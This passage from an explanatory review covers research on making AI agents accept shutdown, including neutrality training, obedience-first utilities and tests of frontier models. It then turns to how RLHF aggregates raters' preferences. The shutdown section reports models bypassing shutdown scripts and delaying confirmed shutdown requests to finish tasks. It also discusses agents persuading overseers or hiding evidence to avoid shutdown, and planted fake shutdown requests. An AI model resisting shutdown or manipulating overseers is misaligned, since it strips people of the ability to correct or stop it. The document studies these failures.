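Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train such agents and tried it on very simple ones that collect coins in a grid. In a typical grid, the agent has two moves, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The training method makes the agent play the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns the reward

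λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. If λ is 0.9 and there are 32 rounds, an agent that always presses the button and takes the better coin earns about 15.9. One that presses it half the time, and always takes the best coin it can reach, earns about 32.7. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the two lengths and has to choose at random.

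The first experiment used a single grid, but in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths. Agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0, and those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The neutral agents also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64–67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that choosing randomly kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

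A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* extends the method to two language models with 8 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice questions, each of which offered a good and a bad option for both a short and a long run. They then tested the models on two sets of 500 questions. The first set had the same format but new kinds of task. In the second, the models could make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible length, as blocking the button does in the table above.

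| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The second test matters more because nobody had trained the models on gambles. In an earlier test, training cut the rate at which a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%, but a model that had only learned to answer at random would also score about 50%. Random answering can't explain the new results, because both models ended well below 50%.

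In theory, the models should never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, but a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still do so almost three times in ten. The Llama model also learned something slightly different from neutrality. It became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length, whereas a neutral agent would choose to influence it.

The theory does not guarantee that a neutral agent will build only neutral agents, because building helpers may be a good way to do the job however long the run lasts. But the easiest helper to make is a copy, and a copy would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend resources hiding its helpers to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

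### Obedience first, the task second

Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead. They start from an agent whose utility is the sum of one term for its task and another for whether it shuts down. If the second term always favours staying on, the agent will resist shutdown, and if it always favours shutting down, the agent will be useless. The term therefore has to favour shutting down when a person has ordered it and staying on otherwise.

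Adding points for obedience to points for the task does not guarantee that the agent will obey. If obeying a shutdown order adds 1,000 points, the agent will disobey when finishing the task is worth 5,000. Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a lexicographic utility, under which the agent compares two options on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie.

| Option after an order to shut down | Obedience | Task |
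|---|---|---|
| Obey, with the task already finished | 1 | 100 |
| Obey, with the task unfinished | 1 | 0 |
| Disobey and finish the task | 0 | 100 |

The agent prefers the first option to the second, and the second to the third. If its preferences satisfied continuity, it would accept a gamble between the first and the third in place of the second, as long as the chance of the third were small enough. But any chance of disobedience lowers the average in the obedience column below 1, so the agent refuses every such gamble, however large the reward for finishing the task.

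Benavoli and colleagues argue that this solves the shutdown problem, and they suggest that developers could rank their own instructions above a user's in the same way. An agent with these preferences does obey an order it has received. But if it expects to obey whatever the person says, its options tie on obedience, and it will get more of its task done if she never orders it to shut down. It therefore has a reason to talk her out of giving the order. To prevent this, designers would have to count such persuasion as disobedience and define it to cover every form it could take.

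The strict ranking could also make the agent much less useful. Suppose it could spend all day checking its microphone to lower the chance of missing an order from one in a million to one in two million. Because obedience comes first, it would check the microphone and never start work. Designers could tell it to ignore differences that small, but then it might accept a long series of tiny risks that add up to a large one. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent would find it hard to learn the right preference about shutdown from examples of people's choices.

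### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem justifies such remedies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) focuses on agents that are about to cause a catastrophe and have been asked to stop. In these cases, he rejects the third assumption, that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button.

His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, which is an unconditional preference. But once told to drop it, the dog would rather do so, which is a preference conditional on the order. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. The request changes the situation because it is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. It also makes interfering with the shutdown an act of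 disobedience, which matters to an agent that cares about people's wishes.

Thornley's 2024 paper already contained an answer to the second point. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether it had learned to avoid all interference or only the kinds it was penalised for. If only those kinds, it might still mislead people, make threats or build a decoy button. Its aversion to interfering might also be too weak to hold when it sees an unusually large prize. He thinks neutrality would be easier to teach, because the rule is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts.

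Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion separately only if the agent were already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that agents won't always do what we want, which is a much weaker claim, and Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish the stronger one. Today's models also learn a lot about what people want without separate training on every case.

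His distinction helps less with the requirement that an agent not prevent people from asking it to shut down. A dog that reliably drops food on command may still learn to eat out of sight, so that nobody gives the command. Until someone asks the agent to shut down, only its unconditional preference applies, and if it prefers to keep running, it has a reason to hide whatever would make people want to stop it. An agent that cared enough about people's wishes wouldn't do this, but developers would then be relying on its having the right values, and Thornley's remedy is meant to work even if the agent has the wrong ones.

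### The price of neutrality

Thorstad also argues that training agents to be neutral imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. In the grid with two coins, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the far coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201. Its usefulness score would still be perfect, because the score measures its coins only against the most it could have collected in the length of time it chose.

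He compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will have more money if you don't pay. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button would give it more time.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their score doesn't measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. They defend it with Thornley's argument that a neutral agent chooses its length at random only when it can settle the length for certain. Under uncertainty, the agent uses the sum and works as well as an ordinary agent that believes it can't affect when someone will shut it down.

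On this account, the tax applies only when an agent could do better by extending its own run. Suppose an assistant's session ends at five, and it could finish a report if it spent a minute asking for another hour. A neutral assistant won't spend that minute, so its user may get an unfinished report. The user could avoid this by setting the session length herself, so the tax may be small where people decide how long agents run. It would be larger for agents that work for weeks without supervision. Nobody has measured the tax yet, because the experiments scored agents only on how well they did for the run length they had chosen.

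### Tests on capable agents

Thorstad also finds the existing evidence of resistance to shutdown weak. In the largest study he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models of 2025 bypassed a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs to continue with a set of maths problems. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

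In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested clear shutdown requests on more recent models. They inserted the requests into recordings of agents working on software. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave each model a way to check that a request really came from its operator. They also ran smaller tests without the check, including some with a fake request hidden in a file that the agent had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, one of their three sets of tasks.

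| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so a low rate in the second column isn't always a good sign. Gemini rarely ignored a real request, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests and many real ones that it couldn't check. It always stopped on these tasks when it could check that a request was real, so some of what looks like resistance is reasonable suspicion.

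In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model explained that the task should come first. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Wanting to finish the task is the motive that Omohundro and Thornley describe, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

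These results support Thorstad in one respect, since several of the most capable models nearly always stopped when they could verify the request, and nobody had trained them to have gaps in their preferences. But the tests covered only whether models stop when asked. The models had no chance to prevent the request, and stopping meant, at most, leaving a piece of software unfinished.

The evidence for neutrality comes from much weaker systems. Small models can learn to be neutral, and their neutrality carries over in part to gambles they weren't trained on. But these models were answering multiple-choice questions and had no real means of resisting shutdown. No experiment has trained a capable agent to be neutral and then given it something to gain by staying on. Cullen and colleagues plan to try their method on agents in Terminal-Bench, where Biyani and colleagues have measured how often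 models without this training refuse to stop.

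## Can the preferences of many people be combined into one objective?

The robot in the off-switch game serves one person, but a chatbot has millions of users who disagree about what a good answer is. Developers still usually train it towards a single objective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under conditions that look mild, such an objective can take only one form. Suppose each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so do society's, meaning the preferences of whoever decides on everyone's behalf. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then, apart from a constant that affects no choice, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

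U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only ticket to a concert. Each gets a utility of 1 from going, 0 from missing it, and 0.5 from watching a recording with the other. If they toss a coin for the ticket, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the recording. Society must then be indifferent too. Because society's preferences satisfy the axioms, it values the toss at the average of its values for the two results, so it must value the recording at that average too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of results. Society's utility therefore changes linearly with each person's utility, as a weighted sum does.

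The indifference condition alone allows zero or negative weights. To rule them out, we must also require society to prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem leaves out fairness. With equal weights, tossing a coin for the ticket ranks the same as giving it to Ann, since both have a total of 1. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. A defender can reply that being treated fairly is part of the outcome, much as "the largest slice on the plate" was for the polite guest, but someone then has to decide how much fairness is worth.

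The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, because the axioms give no way to compare Ann's utilities with Ben's. Multiplying hers by 10 wouldn't change her preferences, but maximizing a sum with equal weights would then give her the ticket every time.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats whose interests count as a question of governance that better engineering can't answer. Developers answer it anyway, because a company that pools its raters' answers has already set the weights by choosing the raters, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They also show that guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In data from 2,387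 people who had compared chatbot answers, maximising average welfare left some of them worse off than if the system had picked answers at random. A guaranteed minimum prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because satisfying a small number of people made everyone else worse off.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what goes wrong when they disagree. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to each, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. The robot could split the cake in half, or give all of it to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green.

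| Rule | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total they will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Decide by colour | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Both prefer to decide by colour, which is in effect a bet. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights will never carry out the bet. If the weights are fairly equal, it splits the cake whatever the colour, and if they are very unequal, it favours the same person every time.

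Critch proves that when principals have different beliefs, a policy can be Pareto optimal (no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another) only if the weights change. The robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what it has since observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving her the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. After a second observation that she also thought nine times as likely as Bob did, her weight would be 81 times his. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the principals share the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and Harsanyi's formula applies again.

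Critch hopes that results like this will make a shared AI system more attractive to two countries that might otherwise race to build their own. But the last column of the table shows that the bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the colour, when they could have had 40. They agree to it only because each thinks the other is wrong. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", and it seems a poor reason to prefer the bet.

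In practice, the loser may refuse to honour the agreement once the cake turns out red. Even a policy that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto optimal, so he will want at least what he could get with his own robot. This gives him a reason to exaggerate how much he could get.

### The economic model inside preference training

Developers can't observe utilities, so they show raters two answers and ask which is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It relies on the Boltzmann formula for people's choices, which for two answers, with β set to 1, becomes

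P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this formula in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce extended it to choices among any number of options. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived it from a theory of random utility, in which an option's utility is a fixed score plus a random part that varies from one choice to the next. People pick the option with the highest utility at the time. Rawat identifies the reward model as the logit model that economists have used ever since.

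The model assumes that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what else is available. In McFadden's counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The model predicts that a third will choose each option, so the share who drive falls from 50% to 33%. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would divide between the two buses.

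When raters see only two answers at a time, the same assumption requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A should beat C by four to one. One person's choices might come close to this, but a group's need not. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The reward model fits these choices best by giving all three answers the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference.

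### When the vote and the average disagree

Suppose 60% of users rate answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% rate A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins by 60 to 40, and the reward model scores it higher. But A's average utility is only 0.6, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. B has the higher average because getting it instead of A lowers the majority's utility by only 0.1 and raises the minority's by 1.

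The result can be better when raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, because they do this more often when they care less about the choice. The table applies the formula to each group, multiplying the difference in utility by β, which measures how reliably people pick the option they prefer.

| β | Majority group picks A | Minority group picks A | All raters pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
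| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60% |

B wins until β reaches about 16. Above that, the majority picks A so reliably that its answers no longer show how weak its preference is.

### A hidden Borda count

With more than two answers, developers' choice of which ones to compare also matters. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, pooling their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others on average. This happens because fitting the reward model adjusts its scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If raters see every pair equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

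Suppose developers add an answer C, a weaker version of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody likes C best. The change raises average utility here only by luck. If developers had instead added a weaker version of A, A's lead would have increased.

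A fitted reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. Rawat describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that shows this for rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. It can happen when the two answers are nearly identical, because ranking that pair correctly barely improves the overall fit, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons may put the pair in the wrong order. Harsanyi's sum, with positive weights, always ranks the unanimously preferred answer higher.

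### How far training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by what they call distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a training method delivers, in the worst case. In the example with two answers and no mistakes, the ratio is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with unlimited data. Many of their results depend on the quantity

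D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 unless β is small.

| Method | Distortion | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least 2.5 | At least 5 |
| Nash learning | Exactly D | 2.5 | 5 |
| RLHF, free to choose any answer | More than D, at most D² | At most 6.4 | At most 25 |
| RLHF, kept close to the original model | At least exponential in β for some problems | – | – |

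Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

Comparisons understate strong preferences, so no method can avoid the first bound. At β = 5, a person who likes one answer better by 0.1 picks it 62% of the time, 12 points more than chance. Someone whose preference is ten times as strong picks it 99% of the time, 49 points more than chance. The stronger preference therefore has only about four times the effect.

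Suppose there are a hundred possible answers. Just under 20% of people rate one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else rates the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. At β = 5, the two groups' choices balance, so every comparison splits evenly. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.2, but a method that guesses will almost always pick one with an average utility of about 0.08. If each person makes several comparisons, a method might find the special answer from patterns in each person's choices, but RLHF and Nash learning are still subject to the bound.

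The last row matters most in practice because developers usually limit how far training can move a model. In an extreme case, β = 10 and there are 10,000 users. All but two rate answer X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1. The other two rate Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Raters see X and Y almost only in comparisons with Z, which nearly always wins. X beats Z about 2.2 times in 10,000, and Y beats Z about 2.5 times because of the two users who prefer it, so the reward model scores Y above X. If the original model hardly ever produces Z and can't move far enough to reach it, training pushes it towards Y. Y's average utility is 0.0002, which is 500 times lower than the 0.1 that X would have given. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion has no upper limit if developers can make the choice of pairs shown to raters unbalanced enough.

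Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not using scores. It looks for a model whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the same limit. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would favour X over Y because most people do. But weak majorities are still a problem. When 60% slightly prefer A and nobody makes mistakes, Nash learning chooses A too.

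These bounds are for the worst case, so we can't use them to estimate how badly a typical chatbot does. They also apply outside training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes, so the top-ranked model may not be the one that serves users best on average.

### Why raters might misreport

All of this assumes that raters answer honestly. A mechanism designer would ask whether they have a reason to. Bergemann and colleagues ask the same question about AI systems.

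*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can retell with two raters. Nina cares only about brevity and Omar only about sources. Answer A is fairly short and cites some sources, while answer B is very short and cites none.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Omar's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
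| Honest total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Nina's value if she pretends to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, a system that maximises the total chooses A. If Nina pretends to dislike sources, the system chooses B, and she gains 0.25 while Omar loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with one existing training method, a single dishonest rater among many can eliminate almost all of the possible benefit.

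The Borda count similarly tempts raters to misreport their preferences, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes. In the example with three answers, B won with an average of 70% to A's 60%. Of every 100 raters, 60 prefer A. If 21 of those 60 falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 59.5% and A wins.

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more options, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking or one fixed voter always gets her favourite. The theorem covers rules that always choose a single winner without using chance.

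Kleine Buening and colleagues use results of this kind to prove a limit on strategyproof training methods, which are methods where no rater can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always picks the answer the first rater prefers. She values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, for a total welfare of 1, when B would have given 9.99.

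### Training that resists misreporting

A method has to make further assumptions to do better. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then use the median for each feature instead of the average. Suppose five raters value brevity at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. The average is 5 and the median is 4. If the last rater claims to value it at 100, the average rises to 23, but the median stays at 4. The first rater could change the median only by claiming a value above 4, which would move the median further from the 2 that rater actually holds.

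The estimates are never exact, so a small incentive to misreport remains. It shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. The method also allows for errors by choosing the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimates. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the loss of average welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving aside logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater also makes 16 times as many comparisons. That would take 64 times as many comparisons in all.

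The guarantee assumes that a model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features like brevity and detail. It also assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many raters. In the example with two answers, 60% of people value A 0.1 more than B, and 40% value it 1 less. The average difference is −0.34, which favours B, but the median is 0.1, which favours A, however many raters there are. So when a large minority cares much more than the majority, the median favours the answer with the lower average value, as the vote does.

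Wojtowicz and colleagues find other strategyproof rules for systems that face a series of choices between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. For each choice, the system can hold a vote or pick a rater at random and do what she would do. Developers can also train a single model to approximately match the random rule's effect on everyone's welfare. In the example with A and B, the random rule chooses A 60% of the time and gives an average utility of 0.74, compared with 0.6 for the vote and 0.94 for the best choice.

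In the worst case, the random rule's loss has no limit, because a small group might care enormously about something that everyone else mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They didn't find it, and the random rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. This is encouraging, but they had to estimate how strongly people felt from their choices, which are poor evidence of strength of feeling.

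Developers can reward raters for accuracy if someone can check their answers later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies raters who report on matters such as traffic and may exaggerate to gain influence. Hao and Duan's system weights each rater by the accuracy of her past reports, and they prove that honesty is then her best policy. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with always following the most accurate rater grows no faster than √T, whereas with the median report it can grow in proportion to T. If the constants were equal, the median's loss could be 100 times as large after 10,000 rounds. But the method needs a fact to check reports against, such as a road sensor reading, and no such measurement exists for whether a joke is offensive.

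Some raters may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one, especially about values. In their analysis of two sets of ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Developers therefore have to decide which answers count as preferences before combining them, and that decision can change the result as much as the choice of voting rule.
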